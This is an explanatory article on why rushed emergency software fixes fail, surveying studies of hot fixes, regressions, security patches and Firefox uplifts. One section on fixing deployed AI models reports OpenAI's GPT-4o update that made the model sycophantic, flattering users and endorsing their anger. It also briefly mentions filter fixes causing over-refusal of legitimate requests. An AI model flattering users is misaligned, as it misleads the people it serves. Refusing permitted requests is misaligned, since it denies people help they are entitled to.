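# Why rushed emergency fixes introduce new failures in software and AI systems

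## What is an emergency fix, and in what ways can it fail?

An emergency fix is an unplanned change that engineers make to a software system in use because a fault is doing harm or soon could. For example, a crash may be stopping customers from paying, attackers may have found a security hole, or an AI chatbot may have begun to give harmful answers. Teams test most software changes and release them together on a planned date. An emergency fix goes out sooner, often with less testing, and sometimes causes a new failure.

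### Hot fixes and hot patches

Researchers call an emergency fix a hot fix, but they have used the term in two ways. *Hot Fixing Software* (Hanna, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 papers from 2000 to 2022. Some used the term for a change made to a program without restarting it, and others used it for any urgent change. The reviewers think the first meaning is probably older. "Hot" described the live system, and because engineers seldom change a live system unless the matter is urgent, the word came to mean urgency. The reviewers propose calling the restart-free technique a *hot patch* and keeping *hot fix* for an "unplanned improvement to a specific time-critical issue" in a system that is in production, meaning in real use. The later journal version, *Hot fixing software* (Hanna, Clark and colleagues, 2025), covers 140 articles from 1986 to 2024 and keeps that definition.

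Hot fixes and hot patches overlap. A bank that closes a dangerous security hole the same afternoon, without restarting the affected server, has made a hot fix using a hot patch. If the bank has to restart the server, it has made only a hot fix. A telephone exchange that installs a routine upgrade without dropping any calls has used a hot patch but hasn't made a hot fix, because there was no emergency.

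The definition leaves "time-critical" open on purpose, because urgency depends on the business. A modest fault may become an emergency if it affects one important customer. Counting emergency fixes therefore requires a working test. For *HotBugs.jar*, Hanna, Sarro and colleagues (2025) searched the records of ten large open-source projects for bugs that developers had reported on the day of a release, labelled as high priority and resolved within the day. The search returned 746 changes, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 679 were hot fixes. This kind of search misses emergencies that arise weeks after a release.

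*Hot Fixing in the Wild* (Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues, 2026) used small language models to pick out urgent bug reports, then dropped those whose repair was slow to start or finish. One model marked 1,348 reports as critical, of which 269 met the time limits; the strictest model marked 148, of which 33 did. Human reviewers often rejected the remaining reports, and overall agreement between people and models was only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. Bug reports that sound urgent often don't get urgent fixes, and any statistic about hot fixes depends heavily on the method used to identify them.

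### Why emergency fixes answer to a different standard

An ordinary fix should cure the fault, leave everything else working and add no technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make code harder to change later. According to the review by Hanna and colleagues, a hot fix only needs to remove the harmful symptom as soon as possible without breaking the system. For a hot fix, engineers prefer a quick temporary change to a slow permanent one, and they accept that it may not work under all conditions.

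Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, argues from experience at Google that an outage does the most damage while users notice it, and that engineers can rarely speed up the search for its cause. Mace would therefore judge a team by how soon it reduces the harm, and leave the diagnosis and lasting repair for afterwards.

Removing a symptom often has a drawback. Talos, a research system covered in the review, uses a program's own error handling to disable a function with a known security hole. This blocks the attack, but people who need the function can no longer use it. Hot fixes are also less likely to include changes to tests. Hanna and colleagues found in their 2026 study that 30 to 50 per cent of hot fixes changed any test files, against about 54 per cent of regular fixes, though the comparison is rough because the hot-fix group held only 37 to 270 proposed changes, depending on which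 model had picked them. The time taken to resolve a hot fix also varies. *Behind the Hot Fix* (Hanna, Elliman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 24 employees of the IT firm Zühlke and 136 practitioners elsewhere, in which the Zühlke staff reported resolving hot fixes in hours on average and the others in days.

The lower standard matters more because teams often do not soon replace a hot fix with a proper one. The 2024 review cites a study of Android apps by Hassan and colleagues, in which emergency updates frequently became permanent. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards institute NIST, recommends that organisations set and enforce dates both for installing the permanent fix and for removing the stopgap.

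### Three kinds of failure

Suppose an online shop has a delivery form with an optional telephone number. An update has added a small check that strips out any spaces, then reads the first character to see whether it is the plus sign of an international number. When a customer leaves the field empty, there is no first character to read, so the program crashes and the order is lost. Complaints are coming in, and one engineer has to act tonight.

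An engineer may write an *incomplete fix*, which leaves some or all of the original fault in place. Suppose a program crashes when it checks an empty field, so she tells it to skip the check whenever the field is empty. If a customer then types a single space, the field is not empty and the check goes ahead. The program strips out the space, finds nothing and crashes as before.

She may instead cause a *regression*, in which something that worked before a change fails after it. Suppose she makes the telephone number required. The crash cannot recur, but the gift-card page uses the same code and has no telephone field, so the shop now refuses every gift-card order, although these orders worked until this evening.

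Or she may write a correct fix but cause a failure when she releases it. Her new code strips the spaces first, tests for an empty result and leaves gift cards alone. To install it, she restarts all the shop's servers at once, which erases the copies of popular product pages that each server kept in memory. Every request then goes to the central database, which can't handle so many, and the whole shop goes offline.

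If the engineer had repeated the exact steps in the first complaint, leaving the field empty and pressing the button, none of her three versions would have crashed. Testing odd variants of the input would have exposed the incomplete fix, and testing the gift-card page would have exposed the regression. Neither test would have revealed the database overload, which occurs only under real traffic. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that a security patch may likewise fail to correct the flaw or may disrupt other software, and that installing it can open a new hole by altering security settings.

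### What else a team can do in an emergency

Besides writing new code, a team can respond with a *mitigation*, a temporary measure that reduces harm without removing the fault. For example, the shop could pre-fill the telephone field with zeros so that few customers would submit it empty. (Mace uses the word more broadly, for any action that lessens the impact of a breakage, including hot fixes.) Like an incomplete fix, a mitigation leaves the fault in place, but the team knows the fault is still there. In *HotBugs.jar*, Hanna and colleagues say that a first change that only eases the symptoms can be useful while work on a durable repair continues. Such a change becomes dangerous if the team mistakes it for a permanent fix and closes the case.

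A *rollback* returns the system to an earlier version, in this case the one without the telephone check. Engineers can do this without knowing why the new version crashes, as long as they know the old one did not. Mace says rollback is probably the most common all-purpose mitigation, but that far too many teams learn during an outage that theirs is unsafe.

A *kill switch* is a control, prepared in advance, that quickly turns off one feature or rule. With one in place, the engineer could disable the telephone check and keep the rest of the update. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, recommends a "Big Red Button" for everything a service depends on. This can be a kill switch or any other simple action that reverses the change behind the trouble. The paper describes how Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the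 engineer responsible for a bad change unplugged a desktop computer before the change could spread from it.

In a *staged rollout*, a team releases a change to a small share of machines or users first, called canaries, and widens it only if nothing breaks. If the shop had restarted a few servers and waited, the strain on the database would have shown while the others were still running. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest keeping this step even in an emergency, with a first stage of a few minutes to a few hours. Walcer and colleagues describe how Google changed a caching setting for all of YouTube at once, fairly sure that it was harmless, and crippled the service for 13 minutes.

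Mitigations can also cause new failures. During a YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried load shedding, in which a service rejects some requests so that it can answer the rest. The attempt triggered a cascading failure, in which trouble in one part of a system overloads the next. Walcer and colleagues concluded that the risk of a mitigation should be proportionate to the severity of the outage, and that teams should practise mitigations beforehand.

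A *postmortem* is an account of an incident, written afterwards. Google's *Postmortem Culture* says it should record the impact, the causes, the steps people took and the changes that should prevent a repeat. A *CVE* is an entry in a public catalogue of known security flaws. CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that each flaw gets a single record, so that specialists can be sure they are discussing the same one. A security hole in software that thousands of shops run would get an entry, but a crash in one shop's own form normally would not.

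### Where an AI company can change a deployed model

A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it. The model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they largely determine what it writes. *Serving software* loads the weights onto the company's machines, passes requests to the model and returns the answers. The *system prompt* contains the company's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. A *safety filter* is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. An emergency fix can change any of these parts, or the company can restore an older version of the model.

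OpenAI used two of these options in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, had recognised the problem by Sunday, and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The prompt change was an edit to ordinary text. According to a comparison published by the software developer Simon Willison, the old wording told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences.

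Changing the weights takes longer. *Fine-tuning* is further training that alters them. OpenAI describes several steps for each GPT-4o update: training on ideal answers, then reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely, then automated evaluations, hands-on checks by staff and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI doesn't say how long these steps take. It had released five major updates in roughly a year, which indicates its normal pace rather than the fastest it could manage in a crisis.

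The entries below for the filter and the serving software are inferences from how those parts work; they do not rest on measured times.

| Place | What changes | How fast | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text of the standing instructions | Within a night for GPT-4o | Restore the earlier text |
| Safety filter | A rule or threshold, or the classifier itself | Probably quick for a rule; slower if the classifier needs retraining | Restore the earlier rule or classifier |
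| Serving software | The programs and settings that run the model | Varies as it does for other software, with the size of the change and the testing | Roll back, provided the older program still works with current data |
| Model version | Which stored set of weights answers users | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Bring the newer version back, faults included |
| Weights | The model's internal numbers, through fine-tuning | Slowest, since evaluation has to follow training | Return to a stored older version |

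Reversal has limits in every row of the table. It cannot take back an answer that someone has already acted on, and restoring an older model also restores its faults. The table also applies only to models that the company runs itself. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot change the copies that other people have downloaded.

The choice of where to make a fix depends on more than speed, because a change to the prompt or the weights can alter behaviour it was not meant to affect, and a filter can also cause problems. Suppose a company wants to stop a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A filter that blocks only the exact wording is an incomplete fix, because users can rephrase the request. A filter that blocks everything on the topic may cause *over-refusal*, in which a model or filter declines legitimate requests. This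 is a regression if those requests worked before the fix. Even a new filter that classifies every message correctly could make the chatbot too slow to use if it takes twice as long per message and the company releases it to all users at once.

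## How often do fixes fail?

Researchers have found that someone later had to correct between about 4 per cent and about 24 per cent of fixes. Much of the variation comes from how they searched. Nobody keeps a register of failed fixes, so researchers look for them in the history of a program's code, which developers save as a series of *commits*, each a recorded change with a short note on its purpose.

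### Fixes to operating systems

The highest figures come from Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*. They sampled fixes for bugs discovered after release in four operating systems: Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system that had been in development for 12 years. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. These figures are minimums because some bad fixes may not have been noticed yet. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, almost half of the bad fixes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

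Concurrency bugs were the hardest to fix, and developers got 39 per cent of those fixes wrong. A concurrency bug can occur when a program does several things at once and the result depends on which happens first. Suppose an online shop has one lamp left and two customers press "buy" at the same moment. If the program checks the stock for both customers before it records either sale, it sells the same lamp twice.

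The usual remedy is a lock, which makes one order wait until the other has finished with the stock record. If the checkout locks the stock record and then needs the customer's account, while the refund program locks the account and then needs the stock record, each can end up waiting for the other, and neither can finish. This is called a deadlock. The lock prevents the occasional double sale, but now the shop occasionally freezes. Ordinary tests will probably miss both faults, because each occurs only when two events happen within a fraction of a second of each other. The blog post mentions deadlocks as a common side effect of this kind of repair, along with older bugs that the original fault had hidden.

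Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes. This figure alone doesn't show that these developers were more likely to make mistakes, because they may also have written 27 per cent of the correct fixes. *Characterizing system failures in commercial and open source systems* (Yin, 2012), a doctoral thesis that includes the same research, concludes only that poor knowledge of the code may raise the chance of a bad fix.

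### Fixes to security flaws

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined security fixes in more than 650 open-source projects. The study began with 3,094 CVEs (catalogue entries for known flaws), each linked to a commit that fixed the flaw. If a flaw had needed more than one commit, the first might have failed.

The catalogue listed several commits for only 11.5 per cent of the flaws, but its staff seldom update an entry after publishing it. Li and Paxson therefore searched each project's history for commits whose messages mentioned the CVE number or the original fix's commit hash. After removing duplicates, they had 682 flaws with several commits.

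A developer may split one fix into several commits, so several commits do not always mean that a fix failed. For 242 of the 682 flaws, developers made all the commits within 24 hours. Li and Paxson treated these as split fixes and excluded them, which left 440. They then examined a random sample of 50 by hand. In 26 cases the original fix was incomplete, and in 17 it was what they call regressive, meaning that it introduced a new error. Four of these cases had both problems. The other 11 had only harmless additions, such as tests or documentation.

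| Step | Flaws | Share of the 3,094 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a recorded fix | 3,094 | 100% |
| Several commits | 682 | 22.0% |
| Several commits, all within 24 hours (set aside) | 242 | 7.8% |
| Several commits over a longer period | 440 | 14.2% |
| Incomplete fix, estimated from 26 of 50 | about 229 | 7.4% |
| Regressive fix, estimated from 17 of 50 | about 150 | 4.8% |
| Either or both, estimated from 39 of 50 | about 343 | 11.1% |

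Li and Paxson round the two main results to 7 and 5 per cent. The combined figure in the last row follows from their counts.

A sample of 50 gives only rough estimates. With a 95 per cent margin of error, incomplete fixes could make up 39 to 65 per cent of the 440, and regressive fixes 22 to 48 per cent. As shares of all 3,094 flaws, these ranges are 5.5 to 9.3 per cent for incomplete fixes and 3.2 to 6.8 per cent for regressive ones. The sample is also too small to show which problem is more common. In it, 22 fixes were only incomplete, 13 were only regressive, and four were both. If the two problems were equally common, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six.

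Developers took a median of 181.5 days to correct incomplete fixes and 33 days to correct fixes that caused regressions. They probably corrected regressions sooner because people complain when something they use breaks, while a partly fixed security flaw may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

Both medians, like the failure rates, leave out every fix that developers finished correcting within a day. Suppose an engineer at the online shop makes the telephone field compulsory at nine in the evening, which blocks every gift-card order, and corrects her mistake by midnight. Li and Paxson's rule would count her two changes as a single fix that caused no failure. Engineers who are watching a live system during an emergency are likely to correct a bad fix on the same day, so the 24-hour rule excludes the cases that a study of rushed fixes would need.

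Li and Paxson (2018), in a shorter article with the same title, justify the rule by saying that any problem among these fixes was at least resolved quickly. That is reasonable for open-source software, because most users install a fix days or weeks after the developer writes it and would never receive the bad version. But at a company that runs a live service, an entire incident can last only a few hours, so a problem resolved that quickly still matters.

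If all 242 same-day cases left out by the rule were failures, the share of flaws with a bad fix would rise from 11 to 19 per cent. Most of the 242 were probably fixes made in pieces, as Li and Paxson assumed, but their sample of 50 included none of them. The search also missed corrections whose notes did not mention the original fix, and some recent fixes had not had time to fail. Li and Paxson therefore describe their estimates as lower bounds.

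### Fixes that developers later undid

Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, studied 8,100 published security fixes. Because reading commits by hand is slow, they wrote a program to find later commits that changed the same function in the same place and reversed part of the fix, either by deleting a line the fix had added or by restoring a line it had removed. They then checked the matches by hand and found that developers had reversed at least part of 476 fixes, or 5.9 per cent, after a median of 64 days.

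Developers corrected some fixes more than once, so there were 557 later commits in all, and 128 of these removed the earlier change entirely. In 2021, for example, the Redis database team fixed a flaw in how the software handled large numbers, then found that the new code failed to release memory it had finished with. The team withdrew the fix and wrote another that dealt with both problems.

Developers sometimes rewrite a fix to tidy the code rather than to correct a mistake. Woo and colleagues used commit messages to judge that 239 of the 476 fixes had needed correcting for security reasons, which lowers the rate to 3.0 per cent. Their sorting was rough, because a message only had to contain the word "fix" or "bug" to count.

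Other features of the method make the rate too low. Woo and colleagues had tested their search pattern on 236 fixes that the catalogue already described as incomplete, and it matched only 72 per cent of the corrections. In the rest, developers had changed other parts of the code. If the program missed the same proportion of failures in the main search, the rate should be about 8 per cent instead of 5.9 per cent. The count of 476 also excludes failures the catalogue had already disclosed.

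One of those disclosed failures was in Electron, a tool for building desktop applications. In 2018 its developers tried to block malicious links with a list of forbidden terms, but the list mishandled upper and lower case, so attackers could still get through. They published the correction under a new CVE number, but only 86 of the 557 later commits appeared in the public catalogue. A company that copies open-source code may therefore install the original fix and believe that it is safe. Woo and colleagues searched 2,000 popular projects for such copies and found 302 half-repaired functions in 95 of them. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, had fixed a flaw in 2014, but its developers found in 2020 that very long inputs still triggered it. Greenplum, a database built on PostgreSQL, still had only the 2014 fix when Woo and colleagues alerted its developers.

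Three projects accounted for 70 per cent of the 476 failures, with 152 in Linux, 114 in the remote-desktop program rdesktop and 66 in the image editor ImageMagick. Projects written in C or C++, languages in which programmers manage memory themselves, had 55 per cent of the 8,100 fixes but more than 90 per cent of the failures. This implies a failure rate of roughly 10 per cent for C and C++ and about 1 per cent for other languages. Developers had to revise only 5 of 1,034 fixes for cross-site scripting, a common website flaw with a standard remedy.

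### Fixes that cause the next bug

In one study of Linux, 3.9 per cent of the fixes for reported regressions caused another reported regression. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) collected 1,579 regressions reported in 57 versions of Linux, and traced 1,148 commits that had caused them and 1,542 that had fixed them. Sixty commits were on both lists.

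These 60 commits linked 133 bugs, 8.4 per cent of the total, into 100 chains. There are so many chains because they overlap. One bad fix can cause two bugs, and each of those may lead to more. The largest group of overlapping chains contained 14 bugs and 24 chains.

One chain of bugs and fixes took 290 days to resolve. It began when developers changed a graphics driver, the program that operates a graphics chip, to cope with faulty start-up software on some computers. After the change, computers could crash when the driver used entries that did not exist in a table of memory addresses. The developers restricted the driver to the valid part of the table, but their new code failed to calculate the table's size on one older Intel chip. Their fix for that problem introduced a third bug in the code that measured the table, and they needed one more commit to correct it. During this work Daniel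 Vetter, the driver's main developer, wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

Drivers, hardware support and power management accounted for 85.8 per cent of the bugs in chains. Linux runs on a vast range of machines, and a developer who has only a few of them cannot check that a fix works on the others. Xiao and colleagues found that, in one version of Linux, bugs in chains took on average 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones. This may be because difficult bugs take longer to fix and are also easier to fix wrongly, rather than because being in a chain makes a bug harder to fix. In 71 per cent of the chains, the first bug was the most difficult.

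*Mitigating Security Risks in Linux with KLAUS* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found far more failures in the same operating system. When Linux developers fix a bug, they often name the earlier commit responsible in the commit message. Wu and colleagues traced these references back through commits from 2012 to 2022 and found 3,706 fixes that developers later named as the source of a bug. In the longest chains, developers needed five fixes to deal with the original bug, which took up to 1,115 days.

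### Why the rates differ

Wu and colleagues found more than 60 times as many faulty fixes in Linux as Xiao and colleagues did. The two teams covered different years, but the main reason for the gap is probably where they looked. Xiao and colleagues counted a fix as faulty only if people had reported both the bug it fixed and the bug it caused as regressions in the public bug tracker, and if the team could trace the new bug to that fix. Wu and colleagues relied on a note that Linux developers routinely write. The table below leaves out their 3,706 faulty fixes because that is a count, and calculating a rate would require the total number of fixes in those years.

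| Source | Fixes examined | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | A sample of fixes for post-release bugs in four operating systems | The fix was incorrect and affected users | At least 14.8–24.4% |
| Li and Paxson | Fixes for 3,094 security flaws in open-source software | The fix was incomplete or regressive, and its correction took more than a day | About 7% incomplete, 5% regressive, 11% either |
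| Woo and colleagues | 8,100 published security fixes | A later commit reversed part of the fix | 5.9%, or 3.0% for security reasons alone |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,542 commits that fixed regressions in Linux | The fix caused another reported regression | 3.9% |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the estimates compared count the same kind of failure. Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement quoted in *Incorrect bug fixes*, estimates that roughly 7 per cent of repairs introduce a new defect. That figure excludes repairs that only fail to fix the original defect, so it is comparable to Li and Paxson's 5 per cent and Xiao and colleagues' 3.9 per cent. Three quite different methods thus give rates of about 4 to 7 per cent for new faults. Jones adds that the rate has exceeded 20 per cent in very complex and badly structured programs.

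The kind of software also makes a large difference. Yin and colleagues studied only operating systems, which are large, old and run many tasks at once. Li and Paxson's collection included Linux but also a website plug-in of four files. Li and Paxson cite an earlier study in which Gu and colleagues judged 9 per cent of fixes in three Java projects to be bad. Java manages memory automatically.

It is unclear whether security fixes fail less often than other bug fixes. Li and Paxson found that the median security fix changed 7 lines of code, compared with 16 for other bug fixes. But smaller fixes may not be more reliable. In the data of Woo and colleagues, the fixes that failed were, if anything, slightly shorter than those that held. Li and Paxson do not say which kind of fix fails more often, because their method undercounts failures.

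### What range is defensible

For software in general, the evidence suggests that between 5 and 25 per cent of fixes are incomplete or introduce a new fault. About 10 per cent is a reasonable single figure for a mixed collection of open-source programs, while 15 to 25 per cent is better supported for operating systems. The true rates are probably higher than the measured ones, because researchers can count a failure only after somebody has noticed it, corrected it and left a record. The evidence is also getting old, since Yin and colleagues published in 2011 and even Woo and colleagues collected no fixes made after March 2023.

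The range excludes failures during release. The shop's engineer overwhelmed the database when she restarted all the servers at once. Her code was correct and nobody needed to change it afterwards, so a researcher who read the code history would have recorded a successful fix.

The range is also not specific to emergency fixes, because the samples mix urgent repairs with routine ones. Most of the security fixes that Li and Paxson studied were not part of a public emergency, since developers had written the fix for 79 per cent of the flaws by the day the flaw became public. More than a quarter of the flaws still open on that day remained open 30 days later, so those fixes do not appear to have been rushed.

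The rate for emergency fixes could well be higher. *Incorrect bug fixes* puts tight deadlines first among the reasons for the failures that Yin and colleagues found, because developers have no time to think about side effects and testers have no time to look for them. But it explains failures after the fact and does not compare hurried fixes with unhurried ones. The rate could also be lower, because a team in a hurry often restores an older version or turns a feature off, which requires little or no new code, and may try only to stop the symptom. Applying the 5 to 25 per cent range to emergency fixes assumes that these effects cancel out.

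## Does haste itself make fixes worse?

Haste probably makes fixes worse, but nobody has measured by how much in real emergencies. Most of the better studies of time pressure in software work find that quality falls when people have less time. Studies of urgent fixes are harder to interpret, because urgent faults differ from ordinary ones in ways that affect the result.

### Why urgent fixes could fail more often anyway

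Emergency fixes can fail more often than ordinary ones even when haste makes no difference, because emergencies may be more common in code that is harder to fix. Suppose the code behind an online shop's checkout is old and complicated, so 20 per cent of fixes there fail, compared with 5 per cent of fixes to the shop's other pages, however long the engineers take. Most emergencies involve the checkout, because a fault there stops sales. If 80 of the shop's last 100 emergency fixes were in the checkout, about 17 of the 100 will have failed. If only 20 of its last 100 ordinary fixes were in the checkout, about 8 will have failed, so emergency fixes will look about twice as risky.

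The difficulty of the code affects both whether a fix is urgent and whether it fails, a problem statisticians call *confounding*. Confounding can make haste look more harmful than it is, but it can also make haste look safer. If engineers make smaller changes in an emergency, or managers refuse the riskiest ones, emergency fixes may fail no more often than others even though hurrying does harm.

Emergency fixes differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once. In the 2026 study by Hanna and colleagues, the typical hot fix changed two or three files, while the typical regular fix changed four. Hot fixes also changed tests less often and had slightly fewer reviewers, averaging 1.8 to 2.2 against 2.3. Smaller changes probably lower the risk of failure, but lighter checking probably raises it. Hanna and colleagues did not measure how many of the fixes later failed, and simply comparing failure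 rates would not have separated the two effects.

Urgent faults are not always difficult. In a study of Android apps that forms part of Hassan's doctoral thesis (2018), Hassan and colleagues identified 1,000 emergency updates among more than 44,000 updates in the Google Play store. They counted an update as an emergency if it came soon after the previous one. According to the 2024 review by Hanna and colleagues, simple developer mistakes caused most of these updates. App makers rarely had to follow one emergency update with another, and the emergency updates often drew a smaller share of negative reviews than the versions they replaced. This suggests that most of the hurried fixes worked. But the earlier versions were bad enough to need replacing almost at once, so they were easy to improve on. Developers might also have left less obvious failures in the fixes for the next ordinary update.

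The best way to test whether haste makes fixes worse would be to randomly assign engineers to two groups, give both groups the same faults, and rush only one. But a company can't leave its payment system broken for a month to find out whether a slower fix would have been better, so researchers have relied mostly on records of past fixes.

### Firefox patches that skipped the queue

The most detailed records come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. During the period researchers studied, new code normally spent six weeks in each of three test channels (Nightly, Aurora and Beta) before reaching the Release channel that most people used. If a change, or *patch*, couldn't wait, developers could ask a release manager to move it straight into a later channel, which Mozilla calls an *uplift*. An uplifted patch missed six weeks of testing for each channel it skipped.

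*Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) examined 7,267 uplift requests from September 2014 to August 2016. Many of the patches fixed crashes, security holes or features that had stopped working properly. Others added new features, so not all were emergency fixes.

| Channel | Uplift requests | Uplifted patches that caused a regression | Median length of faulty patches | Median length of clean patches |
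|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 4,368 | 8.8% | 155 lines | 34 lines |
| Beta | 2,614 | 8.3% | 141 lines | 32 lines |
| Release | 285 | 7.9% | 108 lines | 27 lines |

The regression rates are almost the same in all three channels, although a patch that went straight to Release could skip the most testing. Managers probably checked Release patches more carefully, because Mozilla discouraged uplifts there and allowed them only for serious problems, so the similar rates do not show that the testing was useless. The Release rate is also imprecise. Only 231 issues had patches uplifted there, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 12 per cent.

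Faulty patches were at least four times as long as clean ones. *An Empirical Study of Patch Uplift in Rapid Release Development Pipelines* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2019), which extends the first study, points out that this is to be expected if every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. In Aurora and Beta, faulty patches also tended to involve slightly more parts of the browser, and slightly longer files with slightly more connections to other code.

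Patches that caused regressions tended to come from more experienced developers, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In Aurora, developers who wrote faulty patches had made a median of 28.5 earlier commits, against 10 for those who wrote clean ones. Three Mozilla release managers guessed that experienced developers get the hardest problems, and one said that "if you call in the big guns, then it's a warning sign". The researchers suggested that managers may also overlook risks in the work of developers they trust. If the release managers are right, this is another case of confounding, because the difficulty of a problem affects both who writes the patch and how likely the patch is to fail.

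The release managers were also surprised that fixes for crashes and security holes so often caused regressions. They thought urgency might have lowered the quality of those fixes. Their opinion is informed, because approving such patches was their job, but crashes and security holes may simply be harder to fix.

### How researchers trace a regression to a patch

To decide which patches had caused regressions, Castelluccio and colleagues used a method called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It starts from the repair of a fault and works backwards. Suppose an engineer at the shop makes the telephone number compulsory on Monday. On Tuesday a customer reports that the shop refuses gift-card orders, and on Wednesday a colleague edits the same line of code to make the number optional again. A researcher using SZZ would take these steps:

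1. Find the reports that describe faults. Castelluccio and colleagues searched for words such as "crash" and "failure". This step should pick out Tuesday's report.
2. Find the commit that fixed each fault, by searching commit messages for the report's number. This leads to Wednesday's commit.
3. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
4. Look up which earlier commit last changed those lines. Here it is Monday's.
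5. Attribute the fault to that commit if it came before the report. Monday came before Tuesday, so Monday's commit gets the blame.

SZZ can miss the real cause or point to the wrong commit. If the colleague had left Monday's line alone and added a new line to exempt gift cards, SZZ would have had no changed line to trace. If somebody had renamed a variable in Monday's line an hour after the engineer wrote it, SZZ would have pointed to the commit that renamed the variable.

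The first step is also imperfect. Castelluccio and colleagues checked a sample of 380 reports by hand. About 87 per cent of the reports their search had flagged were about faults, and the search had caught about 78 per cent of the fault reports in the sample. Long patches are probably wrongly blamed more often than short ones, because they contain more lines that a later fix might touch. The method may therefore exaggerate the effect of patch size.

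### Are uplifted patches worse than ordinary ones?

Neither Mozilla paper reports how often ordinary Firefox patches caused regressions, so there is no equivalent figure to compare with the rate of about 8 per cent for uplifted patches.

Castelluccio and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that uplifted patches are generally better than others, because fewer issues with uplifts needed further work. Developers had to return to 196 of the 4,958 issues with uplifts, or 4 per cent. Two earlier studies had found that 23.8 and 32.8 per cent of Mozilla issues in general needed more than one patch.

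The comparison is unfair to ordinary patches. The 2019 paper did not count a failure if a patch failed in Nightly and its developer corrected it before the uplift, even though the issue had needed more than one patch. When the researchers looked for issues with repeated uplifts, they also ignored any second uplift that came less than three days after the first, which leaves out the quickest corrections. Release managers had also already rejected some of the riskier patches. In Beta, rejected patches involved files about twice as long as those in accepted patches.

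Uplifted patches that went to Release, presumably the most urgent, were the most likely to need further work. The share that needed it was 3.5 per cent in Aurora, 4.3 per cent in Beta and 5.6 per cent in Release. Patches that had no effect on the fault made up 0.5 per cent of uplifts in Aurora and 2.5 per cent in Release. Castelluccio and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the faults. Many of these Release patches dealt with faults that developers could not easily reproduce, so they had to try a fix without knowing whether it would work.

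The release managers gave another reason for some incomplete fixes. When a problem was very urgent, they often asked for a workaround or a partial fix and left the full repair for a later version. Urgency led to these incomplete fixes only because the managers had decided that a partial fix now was better than a full one later.

### Did the most hurried patches fail most often?

Castelluccio and colleagues measured four times for each patch: how long the review took, how long the patch had been in Nightly before the uplift request, how long the manager took to decide, and how soon the next release was due. If haste were the main cause of regressions, these times should have been shorter for faulty patches than for clean ones. None of the four differed significantly between faulty and clean patches in any channel.

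This is only weak evidence that haste is harmless. All the patches were hurried by Mozilla's normal standards, so the researchers were comparing hurried patches with very hurried ones. Managers may also have decided faster on easier patches, which could hide any harm from haste. For the Release channel, they took a median of about half an hour to accept a patch and about three days to reject one, and they said they take longer over complex cases.

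The 2019 paper offers weak evidence that haste matters. Among the Beta uplifts it examined that had caused regressions, 37.5 per cent caused a regression more severe than the original problem. The patches with these more severe regressions tended to have shorter reviews and to arrive closer to the release date than the other Beta patches in the sample. The release managers suspected that these patches were rushed, but the differences were not statistically significant.

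Haste can also do harm by reducing testing. Castelluccio and colleagues judged that more testing might have caught 20 of the 67 regressions that reached users in Beta and 3 of the 12 in Release. People other than the original reporter could reproduce these faults, which either affected a widely used feature, website or set-up or appeared in data that Firefox sent back automatically. About half of the regressions would have been very hard to prevent with extra testing, for example because developers had found them by reading the code or with tools that did not exist at the time of the uplift.

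### Do faster release schedules cause more faults?

A team can release software often without hurrying any particular change. In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a major version of Firefox every six weeks instead of about once a year. Khomh, Adams and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, compared versions from before and after the switch. They found no significant difference in bugs reported per day after a release or in crashes per day.

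After the switch, Firefox did crash sooner, typically after running for 6 minutes instead of 11. A Mozilla engineer told the researchers that other big changes to the browser at about the same time were the likely reason. Developers also fixed bugs faster, in a median of 6 days instead of 16, but they fixed a smaller share of them. One explanation from inside Mozilla was that harder bugs were now pushed back to later releases, so the shorter time may partly reflect an easier set of bugs.

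The study provides reassuring evidence about frequent releases but little evidence about emergencies. Under the new schedule, versions came out closer together, but each still took at least 18 weeks to pass through the test channels. A developer who missed one release had to wait only six weeks for the next, which may have reduced the pressure to rush. An uplift, by contrast, lets a change skip some or all of those 18 weeks.

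DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people who work in software about how quickly their teams release changes and how often those changes cause trouble. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, DORA measures stability in two ways. The *change failure rate* is the share of releases that fail. The *rework rate* is the share of releases that are unplanned and respond to a problem in the live system, so it is roughly the share that are emergency fixes.

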